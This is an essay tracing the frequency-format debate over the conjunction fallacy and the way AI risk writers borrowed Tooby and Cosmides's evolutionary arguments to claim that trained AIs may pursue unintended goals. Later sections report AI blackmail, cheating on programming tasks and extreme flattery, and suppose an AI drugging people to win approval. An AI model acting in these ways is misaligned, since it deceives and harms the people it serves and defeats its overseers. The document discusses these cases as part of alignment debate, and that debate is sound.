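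Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same issue of *Psychological Review*, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. He counted thirteen biases in the 1974 article, five of them with examples that involved single events. He agreed that Tversky and Kahneman were the first to show the effect of counts on the conjunction fallacy, but pointed out that he had cited them for it in every article they mentioned. He added that they had paid the result little attention in 1983 and never mentioned it in some four pages of discussion. This is not quite fair, because their discussion notes that minor variations in the health survey had a marked effect on errors, though it doesn't single out the change to counts.

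On the main empirical question, the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that stating problems in counts sometimes reduces some errors, but objected to the claim that it makes errors disappear. Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed all frequency judgments are sound, that there was "no doubt" they can fail, and that his own work was about predicting when they would. Kahneman and Tversky had some reason to think he was claiming more, since he had titled his 1991 paper *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*.

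Kahneman and Tversky discussed Cosmides and Tooby only in a footnote. They accepted that using counts had made the disease problem easier, but thought cues to how the groups fit together readily explained this effect. They called the evolutionary interpretation "speculative".

### Whether the norms are too narrow

Gigerenzer's deeper objection was that Kahneman and Tversky had picked a rule of probability as the standard of good reasoning without asking what the problem meant to the people answering it. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", and someone who reads the word in either sense may reasonably choose "feminist bank teller". People may also understand "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Gigerenzer cited studies in which between 20% and 50% of participants seemed to read it that way.

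Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated both possibilities in 1983. To avoid the word "probable", they offered students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so any series of rolls that wins on the longer also wins on the shorter. Among students who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer sequence, which has a higher proportion of green and so looks more typical of the die.

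Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether doctors broke the conjunction rule because they assumed that a symptom listed by itself was the patient's only symptom. An average of 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one as more probable than the unusual symptom. Of the 62 doctors who were then asked how they had interpreted the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among those the patient had. Misreading the question therefore doesn't explain why most of the doctors broke the rule.

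Gigerenzer replied to the dice result by citing the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who found in 1988 that errors on the dice problem also largely disappeared when people judged frequencies. This is further evidence that people make fewer errors with frequencies, but it doesn't explain why people chose the worse bet when they had a chance to win $25.

The two sides also argued over whether the rule should apply to single events. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that most people think a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would treat the opposite statement as a mistake. Gigerenzer imagined asking whether a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week or within a year. A sensible listener might take "within a year" to mean after the first week, and answer "within a week". That listener has correctly answered a different question, so the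 example supports Gigerenzer's point about interpretation but gives no reason to abandon the rule once the meaning is clear.

### Whether the heuristics are too vague

Gigerenzer also argued that terms such as representativeness explain too much. A researcher can attribute neglect of the base rate to representativeness, and too much weight on it to anchoring, which means starting from a number and adjusting too little. He compared such explanations to that of the doctor in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because of its sleep-inducing properties. He thought Kahneman and Tversky did much the same when they wrote that counts help by providing a salient cue that makes the right answer obvious.

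Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness separately from probability. One group ranks statements about Linda by how well they fit her description, and another ranks them by how probable they are. In the 1983 experiments, the two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.98. Representativeness is therefore a testable explanation of judgments in problems like Linda's. It is less useful for predicting when people will set the heuristic aside and follow the conjunction rule. Kahneman and Tversky did not claim to have a full account of this. They compared their heuristics to the principles of Gestalt psychology, which help describe how people see patterns but do not predict how people will group the elements of every display.

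In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a detailed comparison of the papers, Collins considers this Gigerenzer's strongest argument but sides with Kahneman and Tversky on most of the others.

### Linda in counts

Fiedler also asked people to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) report in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that only 22% of his participants broke the conjunction rule in one experiment and 17% in another, compared with the 80% to 90% typical of the original version. Across all seven problems in his first experiment, the rate fell from 73% to 23%. Jones, Jones and Frisch (1995) reported a much smaller drop, from 85% to 81%, although it is unclear whether they asked for counts or percentages.

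Kahneman and Tversky accepted Fiedler's result because it matched what they had found with the health survey. But under their explanation, counts should help only if the same person considers both groups. Someone who sees only "bank tellers and active feminists" has no other group to compare it with and should still answer by resemblance.

To test this, they asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. When 36 students estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. Two other groups each estimated only one of these numbers, along with the number of high school teachers. The median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, a statistically significant difference.

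Gigerenzer objected that no one in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, because no one had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky replied that by the same logic a clinical trial could never show that one drug works better than another, since no patient takes both. They are right that comparing separate groups can reveal an inconsistency. Because chance decided which question each student received, the difference between the groups indicates that the same students would have tended to give incompatible numbers depending on which question they saw.

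The result also limits how much the Linda problem can support the frequentist-mind hypothesis. Cosmides and Tooby could say that the failure of the separate groups does not count against the hypothesis, because the question asks for a frequency among 1,000 women whom participants have never observed. But participants have not observed the 100 women in Fiedler's version either, so by the same reasoning its success cannot count in the hypothesis's favor.

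Hertwig and Gigerenzer offered another explanation, based on the meaning of words. They asked 18 students in Munich to paraphrase "probability" as used in the Linda problem, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When 20 other students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 paraphrases were mathematical. On this account, people do better with counts because "how many" leaves less room for interpretation.

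A test on students in Salzburg separated the word "probability" from the other cues in the Linda problem. When the problem described 200 women and asked how many were bank tellers, 13% of the students broke the conjunction rule. When it described only Linda and gave no number of women, but still asked "how many", 16% did. When it described the 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, picked from them at random, was a bank teller, 67% did. Mentioning the size of the group, which Tversky and Kahneman had thought important, made little difference. They could still reply that "how many of these women" is itself a question about a group, and so provides the cue they had in mind.

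If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, their result also weakens the evolutionary argument, because a clearer question would help people whether or not they had a mechanism for frequencies. Part of the benefit of Fiedler's version also comes from the form of the answer. Its participants gave numbers, while those in the original usually ranked statements, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that this difference accounts for about 30 of the 70 percentage points between the two versions.

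### Adversaries run an experiment together

Ralph Hertwig had meanwhile challenged Kahneman and Tversky's test with separate groups. He argued that some students might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to include all the bank tellers and all the feminists, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. In an unpublished study in 1997, he gave the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" to 30 students, who estimated on average that it described 337 out of 1,000 women. Another group estimated 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", about the same as the 132 for bank tellers alone.

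Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, instead of exchanging further replies. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes this as an adversarial collaboration. Both expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the conjunction effect. Hertwig expected the same of "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as meaning bank tellers plus feminists, but Kahneman did not.

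Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one category: bank tellers, feminists or some combination of the two. Each also answered a similar question about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, for whom "artist" was the likely description and "Republican" the unlikely one. In the first experiment, with about 108 people in each group, participants also estimated the number in an unrelated category, such as high school teachers. The second experiment had about 96 people in each group and left out the unrelated category. In the third, with about 40 in each group, participants saw five additional categories and ranked all six before giving numbers.

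The table shows the average estimates. The last column is from a replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. An asterisk marks a combination that people judged significantly more common than the unlikely group alone.

| Estimated number out of 100 | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra category | Experiment 3: five extra categories | 2021: no extra category |
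|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers **and** feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* | 18.8* |
| Linda: bank tellers **and are** feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* | 19.6* |
| Linda: bank tellers **who are** feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested | not tested |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans **and** artists | 33.1 | 42.7* | 22.9* | 15.2 |
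| James: Republicans **and are** artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4* | 15.6 |
| James: Republicans **who are** artists | 26.5 | 24.0 | not tested | not tested |

Neither opponent had predicted the results of the first experiment. The effect appeared for Linda even with "who are," which both had expected to prevent it, and no wording produced it for James. Hertwig then proposed dropping the unrelated category, and the results of the second experiment matched his original expectations. Kahneman proposed adding more categories and a ranking. With these changes, "and are" produced the effect again for Linda and, for the first time, for James.

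The extra categories seem to have changed how people answered. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave two numbers that added up to 100, although the instructions didn't call for this. Someone who answered 60 for high school teachers would answer 40 for the other group, whatever it was. These participants were more likely to show the effect.

Hertwig concluded that the ambiguity of "and" explained the second experiment well but played a smaller role in the other two. He also argued that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing particular extra categories. With five extra categories, the estimate for bank tellers dropped from 21 to 14, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed.

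Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments, but called the second's result a complete surprise. He suggested that people who judge a single item pay closer attention to its wording, while people who compare several items rely on a general impression. He admitted that he had thought of this only after seeing the data. He also accepted that the experiments had found conditions in which people override representativeness. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of the causes of the effect.

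### The replication

Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited 1,032 people online, about 258 for each question, and registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They left out the extra categories, as the second experiment had, because the ambiguity of "and" had seemed to matter in that design.

For Linda, the effect appeared with both phrases, and each difference was about half a standard deviation. The less ambiguous phrase, "and are", did no better than "and", and a further test ruled out more than a small advantage for it. The finding that had most favored Hertwig therefore did not recur, so Kahneman's explanation of it is no longer needed. People judging a single item in plain language still thought that feminist bank tellers were more common than bank tellers.

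For James, there was no effect, and the estimates for the combinations were slightly lower than for Republicans alone. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James fits his stereotype less well. People thought that 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. They also found it easier to imagine James as a Republican than Linda as a bank teller. Earlier research found that the error is most common when one part of the combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely. The explanation fits Kahneman and Tversky's theory, but it was proposed after the results were known, and two descriptions are too few to test it.

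The replication also included questions about the American population, whose answers were inconsistent in a different way. On average, people estimated that 21% of women, 10% of men and 9% of all people were bank tellers, but the figure for all people should lie between those for women and men. Some people may have misunderstood the questions, and the questions asked for percentages rather than counts, but the answers do not look like they came from an accurate mental record.

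### Overconfidence

Gigerenzer also used studies of overconfidence to argue that counts remove errors. In a typical study, people answer many questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and say how confident they are in each answer. He reported that people who were overconfident about single answers were not overconfident when he asked them how many of 50 questions they had got right.

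To a Bayesian, people's confidence in their individual answers should agree with their estimate of how many are right. Someone who is on average 80% confident in 50 answers should expect 0.80 × 50 = 40 of them to be right. If they expect only 35, at least one of the judgments is wrong. Gigerenzer thought the two judgments were not comparable, because confidence in one answer is not a frequency.

Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people's confidence in single answers differs from their estimates of how many they got right, but not that the estimates are accurate. In a study that R. S. May reported in 1987, students answered 72% of questions about psychology correctly. Their average confidence in their answers was 81%, and they estimated that they had got 63% right, so both judgments were off by nine points, in opposite directions. Kahneman and Tversky explained the gap with a distinction they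 had drawn in 1979 between the inside view and the outside view. People judging a single answer take the inside view and look at the arguments for it, while people estimating a total take the outside view and consider how hard such questions usually are.

Gigerenzer's second explanation for overconfidence was that researchers had chosen too many misleading questions. He argued that questions about two cities selected at random should not produce overconfidence, because the clues people normally use would be as reliable as usual. Some experiments with random selection found no overconfidence, but their questions were fairly easy. Others, with slightly harder questions, found substantial overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that difficulty matters more than selection. They also pointed to overconfidence in forecasts of recessions and in medical diagnosis, where no experimenter picks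 the questions. Gigerenzer replied that his theory already specified when overconfidence would appear, vanish or reverse, and that Kahneman and Tversky had not dealt with those predictions.

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, examined the broader proposal that people make fewer errors when they predict frequencies for a set of cases. They found that asking for frequencies often made little difference to the quality of judgments and sometimes made it worse. Together with May's figures, this suggests that the match between estimated and actual scores in Gigerenzer's study depended on the questions and was not a general property of thinking in frequencies.

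Kahneman and Tversky said the remaining disagreement was about standards, not psychology. They gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that she is 99% confident of a complete recovery. If only 75% of patients recover completely when she says this, the patient has reason to be upset. Her record over many operations can show that her confidence was too high, even though it concerned a single operation.

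## What AI risk writers took from Tooby and Cosmides

The claim that Yudkowsky quoted in 2007 is about what people want, not how well they reason, so it played no part in the disputes over Linda and the disease test. Tooby and Cosmides developed it while arguing with other researchers who applied evolution to behavior. Yudkowsky drew for years on the chapter that contains it, and what he took from the chapter changed as his thinking about AI changed.

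### What natural selection builds

Many of the researchers Tooby and Cosmides were arguing with looked for ways people's present behavior increased their reproductive success. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they objected that this approach gets the causes wrong. Past selection produced an organism's mechanisms, and if its behavior helps it reproduce today, that is because today's conditions happen to resemble the earlier ones.

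They blamed the mistake on a confusion between evolution and the organism. Selection tends to increase fitness, which is success in passing on genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives. People naturally call fitness the goal of evolution, and then assume organisms have the same goal. Physicists similarly say that a muon "wants to decay", but this does no harm as long as they remember it is a metaphor.

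Two years later, Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, concluded that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They reasoned that mutation produces variants of a mechanism, and that variants become more common if they help their bearers or their bearers' relatives reproduce under the conditions of the time. Over many generations, this builds mechanisms that fit whatever those conditions had in common. Each individual inherits these mechanisms, which produce its behavior in response to its surroundings. Selection cannot adjust that behavior to suit the individual's situation. The behavior will often be useful anyway, but it may not be if conditions have changed.

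Some of these mechanisms work by pursuing goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides were sure that none of them has the goal of maximizing fitness. They added that such a goal was "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system", though they noted that a few colleagues held somewhat different views.

Their example is a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask whether people have an evolved preference for salt, and how that preference matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch when most human evolution took place.

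### The taste for sugar

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky makes the same point with sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce. People who liked sweet and fatty food ate more of it and left more descendants, until the genes for this preference spread through the whole species. He describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuits that reinforce behavior. It makes people want more of what they have just eaten, but it cannot detect whether calories are scarce.

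Where chocolate is cheap, the same sensor sends the same signal. The person eats more chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, whereas the taste originally spread because it had the opposite effect. Overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have changed the sensor. Taste also doesn't register that bread lacks micronutrients our ancestors reliably got from leaves and nuts.

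The two views of organisms predict different tastes in food. *Adaptation executors*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, points out that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. People's tastes do not generally change in this way.

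Yudkowsky adds that no one who deliberately pursued genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since one cookie does a healthy person almost no harm. His example only requires that people keep eating sweets after doing so has stopped helping them reproduce, and they plainly do.

### A guide to building minds

Yudkowsky had first used the 1992 chapter for a different purpose. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) based a theory of how to build an AI on the Integrated Causal Model, Tooby and Cosmides's account of how evolution produces the mind.

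Yudkowsky took from this account the principle that complex adaptations are nearly always universal within a species. Suppose an eye needs separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene is present in 20% of the population, independently of the others. The chance that someone has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A gene for a lens would almost never occur alongside the other four, so selection would hardly favor it. Complex organs therefore evolve in steps, with each new part spreading only after the parts it depends on have become common. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all people share and ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

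Yudkowsky also used the chapter to criticize AI research. Tooby and Cosmides had written that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on "simple and general" principles. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that a single simple process would explain intelligence the way an equation explains the motion of planets. He thought a mind needed many interdependent, specialized parts, and that researchers had mistaken individual tools, including neural networks, for the whole.

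This part of what he borrowed describes today's leading AI systems poorly. They are large neural networks, and their developers rely on general training methods instead of designing a separate part for each mental function, though specialized parts may form during training.

Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the paper long before that. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he wrote that in 2002 he had been describing the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence while believing he was writing about AI. He dates the change to when he fully understood the idea of an optimization process, meaning any process, such as natural selection or human engineering, that steers toward some outcomes over others. In his later work, he used evolution less as a source of designs for AI and more as an example of what optimization can produce.

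He had already warned in 2002 that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general", because evolution had adapted their thoughts and emotions to hunter-gatherer life. This warning became his main theme when he next used the chapter.

### Why an AI might not resemble a person

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) repeats the argument about complex adaptations. He cites Tooby and Cosmides for that argument and for "the psychic unity of humankind", the principle that all people have the same basic mental machinery.

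He then concludes that our ancestors could predict what others would do by imagining themselves in the same position, because every powerful intelligence they met was another human. He argues that people also use this method on things that do not share human machinery, where it fails.

His example is the old science fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The woman looked attractive to the artist, who treated this as a fact about her rather than about human men and probably never considered whether a giant insect would agree. If challenged, the artist might reply that an advanced species would learn to appreciate soft skin and re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want that change. Anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would decide to become kind may be making the same mistake.

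Yudkowsky supports the point with a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God could attend to many things at once, but they often described God as doing one thing at a time when they retold stories about God or answered questions about them. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, and they made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less often.

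Yudkowsky then asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. The map makes it reasonable to doubt that an AI will be like a person. But it does not show where the AIs that engineers build will fall, and an AI trained on human writing might fall close to the human circle.

### Why people don't simply want descendants

Yudkowsky posted *Thou Art Godshatter* in the same month as the essay on taste buds. In it, he asks why evolution did not produce people who care only about reproducing. Such people would eat because they knew they needed food to have children, and would give up candy once it became harmful. They would have no interest in sex with birth control. The essay doesn't cite Tooby and Cosmides, and it contradicts them on one point. They thought it was probably impossible to build fitness into any computational system as a goal. Yudkowsky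 thinks it is possible in principle, and that humans lack this goal because of the order in which things evolved.

Rewards evolved long before planning. An animal that eats sugary food in the fall can store fat, survive the winter, mate in the spring and have offspring in the summer. Its brain could not work out this chain of events, but it didn't need to, because the food tasted good. Selection gave animals rewards that were tied closely to what they did in the moment and only loosely to how many offspring they eventually had.

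When our ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant redesigning the brain all at once, and evolution can only make changes that help immediately. An early human who did want to maximize fitness would also not have known how, since biologists have only begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success in the last century.

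The disagreement matters for AI because if no computational system could have such an abstract goal, engineers could not give one to an AI. Yudkowsky instead attributes the obstacle to how evolution works. An engineer can redesign a whole system at once, so on his account an AI that pursues a single abstract goal remains possible.

Yudkowsky is glad that evolution did not produce fitness-maximizers. He describes human motives as "a thousand shards of desire", which include love for one's children, music and learning for its own sake. People can welcome this outcome because the desires are their own. The makers of an AI would be in evolution's position, and might not welcome the goals their AI developed.

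### Three inferences

Yudkowsky's texts contain three inferences that are easy to run together:

1. Human motives are contingent products of selection.
2. An AI need not share human motives.
3. An optimizing process can produce a mind that pursues something other than what the process selected for.

Tooby and Cosmides argued directly that human motives are contingent, and that people would now enjoy and fear different things if our ancestors had faced different conditions.

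Yudkowsky's conclusion that an AI need not share those motives depends on the further premise that they do not come automatically with intelligence. An intelligent system could lack a taste for sweets, for example. The conclusion would hold even if training worked perfectly, because an AI could want exactly what its makers intended and still be nothing like a person. It is a warning to people who expect an AI to be kind even if no one makes it kind.

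It is more troubling that an optimizing process could produce a mind with other aims, because this could happen even to developers who try to make an AI kind. One clear case is enough to show that it is possible, and people who use contraception provide one. But one case is little evidence of how often this happens with other processes, such as AI training.

### The dispute over specialized mechanisms

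In November 2007, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* asked him whether Tooby and Cosmides were right that domain-specific mechanisms dominate human intelligence because of the combinatorial explosion. In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possible ways to interpret a situation and act on it grows enormously with each added choice, so a mind that started with no built-in guidance would have too many possibilities to search.

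Yudkowsky replied that Tooby and Cosmides were closer to the truth than the view they opposed, which they call the Standard Social Science Model, but had gone slightly too far the other way. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) say the model's central assumption is that the mind is much like a blank slate, consisting mostly of general-purpose mechanisms for learning and reasoning.

In his reply, Yudkowsky used Tooby and Cosmides's point about combinatorial explosion against them. He argued that humans can learn far more tasks that their ancestors never faced than chimpanzees can. There are too many such tasks for evolution to have supplied a mechanism for each, so humans must owe this ability to parts that serve many tasks, such as memory and categorization. He compared these parts to the heart, which is specialized for pumping blood, not for running down prey. He had made the same comparison in a 2002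 paper, which he now called an incomplete reply to Tooby and Cosmides.

His argument is strong against the idea that the mind has only mechanisms for particular ancestral tasks, but Tooby and Cosmides can answer that old mechanisms also help with new tasks. They wrote in 1990 that even conscious planning depends on sorting new situations into categories that evolution shaped. The two sides disagree about how much of the mind is specialized, and Tooby and Cosmides had not changed their position in the 2015 text.

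The disagreement also gave Yudkowsky no particular reason to reject the frequentist hypothesis, because a mechanism that could keep count of successful hunts, rainy days and trees with red fruit would serve many different tasks. In that respect it would be more like memory than face recognition.

### From taste buds to sucralose

Eighteen years later, the evolved-goals argument was central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment, but then people used technology to make Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what people pursued and what had helped their ancestors grew large once people had more power over their surroundings. Soares expects an AI that is helpful today to change in a similar way.

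The economist Robin Hanson lists more of the book's examples in a review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). According to the book, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like enormous colorful tails. Hanson paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances.

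AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains how this might happen with AI. Developers cannot directly give a system a desire to be helpful, so they reward something they can observe, such as people's approval of its answers. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that it could get the most approval by drugging people into expressing happiness. It might also have acquired a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

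Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more than that training can produce the wrong motives. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as writing that an AI's eventual preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. The comparison with evolution cannot support such a strong conclusion on its own, so they also argue that some problems will stay hidden until an AI is powerful, when developers can no longer correct them.

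AI risk writers have mentioned Tooby and Cosmides much less often as the argument has spread. Yudkowsky still listed their 1992 chapter in the references of *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a Springer collection in 2012, and the LessWrong Wiki entry opens with their words about adaptation-executers. But Soares credited no psychologist when he explained the example of tasty food, and Barnett and colleagues criticize the comparison with evolution without mentioning Tooby and Cosmides. The idea can circulate without its source because readers can follow it from the example of sweet food alone, without knowing that it began in a dispute among evolutionary researchers.

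### Evolution and gradient descent

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a strong objection to the comparison. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent. They measure how far the network's output is from what they want, calculate how a small change to each of its parameters (adjustable numbers) would affect the error, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it. They repeat this many times. The method therefore acts directly on everything in the network that determines its behavior.

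Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Evolution is like a developer who can adjust a learning procedure but not the network it trains. Barnett and colleagues argue that it is no surprise such indirect control produced unexpected motives, and that this is weak evidence about what direct control will produce.

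They think gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, since both change the connections that determine behavior. For example, they say, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* had used the same difference against the fear, also drawn from evolution, that AI will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did. He argues that humans made this leap when they became able to pass on substantial knowledge to the next generation, instead of losing nearly all of it whenever someone died. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training single large models, so he sees no comparable leap still to come.

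Defenders of the comparison can reply that developers can control every parameter without controlling the network's motives. Gradient descent changes a network according to its output on the training examples. If two sets of motives would produce the same output on every example, that output gives no basis for selecting the set the developers intended.

A commenter gave this reply to a different objection, raised in the LessWrong post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, which argues that selection never aimed at fitness, so humans did not miss any target. The commenter answered that a selection process always favors everything that produces the same results as the intended criterion under the existing conditions, and that no one in evolution's place could have selected for the pursuit of fitness itself without also selecting for the traits that went with it.

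This reply shows that direct control does not remove the problem, but not how serious the problem is, because gradient descent might still tend to find the motives developers want. The example of the child doesn't settle the matter either, because on Tooby and Cosmides's view, children learn from their culture through evolved mechanisms, and an untrained network has no such mechanisms.

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery by AI systems as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the cases fit human-like motives better. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, see it plotting to kill everyone.

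Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behavior by AI systems weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to imitate people and seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behavior this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

People trust a coworker partly because they know that other humans have much the same motives as they do, an idea called psychic unity that Yudkowsky took from Tooby and Cosmides in 2006. They cannot assume this of an AI, which weakens the comparison with the coworker, so they have to rely more on how the AI behaves and on what researchers can learn about its inner workings. Human evolution is a good reason to check whether an AI has the motives its developers intended, but a poor basis for estimating how often AIs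 will lack those motives.

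## How AI risk writers and their readers treated the frequentist hypothesis

On June 4, 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a message titled *Two draft papers*, announcing both his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter on AI cites Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 work. Their research was more relevant to the chapter on biases, which deals with how well people judge probabilities, the subject of their 1996 paper. But the published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), cites nothing by Cosmides, Tooby or Gigerenzer and does not mention the dispute over frequencies.

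This omission is the best evidence that AI risk writers drew selectively on the two authors' work, because Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for people estimating the risk of human extinction. His other texts on probability, and the debates among his readers on LessWrong, are mostly about how to think clearly in general. They show what he knew and which arguments his readers had seen, but not what AI risk writers as a group believed.

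### The chapter on biases

Yudkowsky expects some readers to suspect that the errors he describes would disappear if experimenters changed their designs. He answers that researchers have already tried "the obvious manipulations" and found the results robust. He writes that the conjunction fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it", and refers readers to a 2002 paper by Sides and colleagues.

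The statement about the conjunction fallacy is defensible if it means only that the error is real. The general assurance is misleading, because asking for counts is an obvious manipulation and it cut errors sharply in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey. They reported that result in the same 1983 article that Yudkowsky cites for the bet on colored dice.

He uses counts himself to show why Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He asks readers to imagine 1,000 women and compare the sizes of the two groups. He evidently expects this to make the rule obvious, but he doesn't tell readers that using counts had the same effect in experiments.

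Yudkowsky also appeals to evolution once in the chapter, briefly, to explain why films such as *Terminator* influence people's expectations about AI even when they know the films are fiction. He writes that in the ancestral environment "there were no moving pictures", so people could believe what they saw. Cosmides and Tooby reason about hunters in much the same way, but they use the ancestral environment to predict what people should be good at, while Yudkowsky uses it here only to explain a weakness.

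Even so, adding the frequency research would leave most of the chapter intact, because many of the biases it describes don't involve the probability of a single event. In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and only $88 to save 200,000.

Some of the evidence Yudkowsky describes is about frequencies. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents cause as many deaths as disease, although disease causes about 16 times as many. Cosmides and Tooby could reply that these people had seen news stories about deaths rather than the deaths themselves. A follow-up study found that errors of this kind correlated strongly with how selectively two newspapers reported causes of death. On that reading, people may accurately count the cases they see and still misjudge the frequencies because someone else selected those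 cases.

The probability of human extinction is even harder to judge, because extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count. If Cosmides and Tooby are right about how the mind handles chance, people should be especially bad at estimating this probability, which supports Yudkowsky's warning.

### Counts as a teaching method

Yudkowsky did not overlook Gigerenzer everywhere. Yudkowsky (2003), in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’ Theorem*, teaches the rule with three versions of a problem about breast cancer screening:

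- **Percentages:** 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it.
- **Counts with a new total each time:** 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and so do 96 of every 1,000 without it.
- **Natural frequencies:** of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 without cancer.

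In the last version, the reader only has to divide 80 by (80 + 950), which gives 7.8%. Yudkowsky reports that around 15% of doctors usually solve the problem with percentages, that they do somewhat better with the second version, and that 46% succeed with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) give the same 46% for physicians who saw the screening problem in frequencies, and 8% for those who saw it in probabilities.

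Yudkowsky cites a 1995 paper by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage for these effects. He is more careful in one respect than Cosmides and Tooby were in their experiments, because he separates natural frequencies from counts that start from a new total. The essay's bibliography does not list Cosmides and Tooby.

He last updated the essay on June 4, 2006, the day he announced his two chapters, and it recommends the chapter on biases for further reading. He therefore knew about the research on frequency formats while preparing a chapter that leaves it out.

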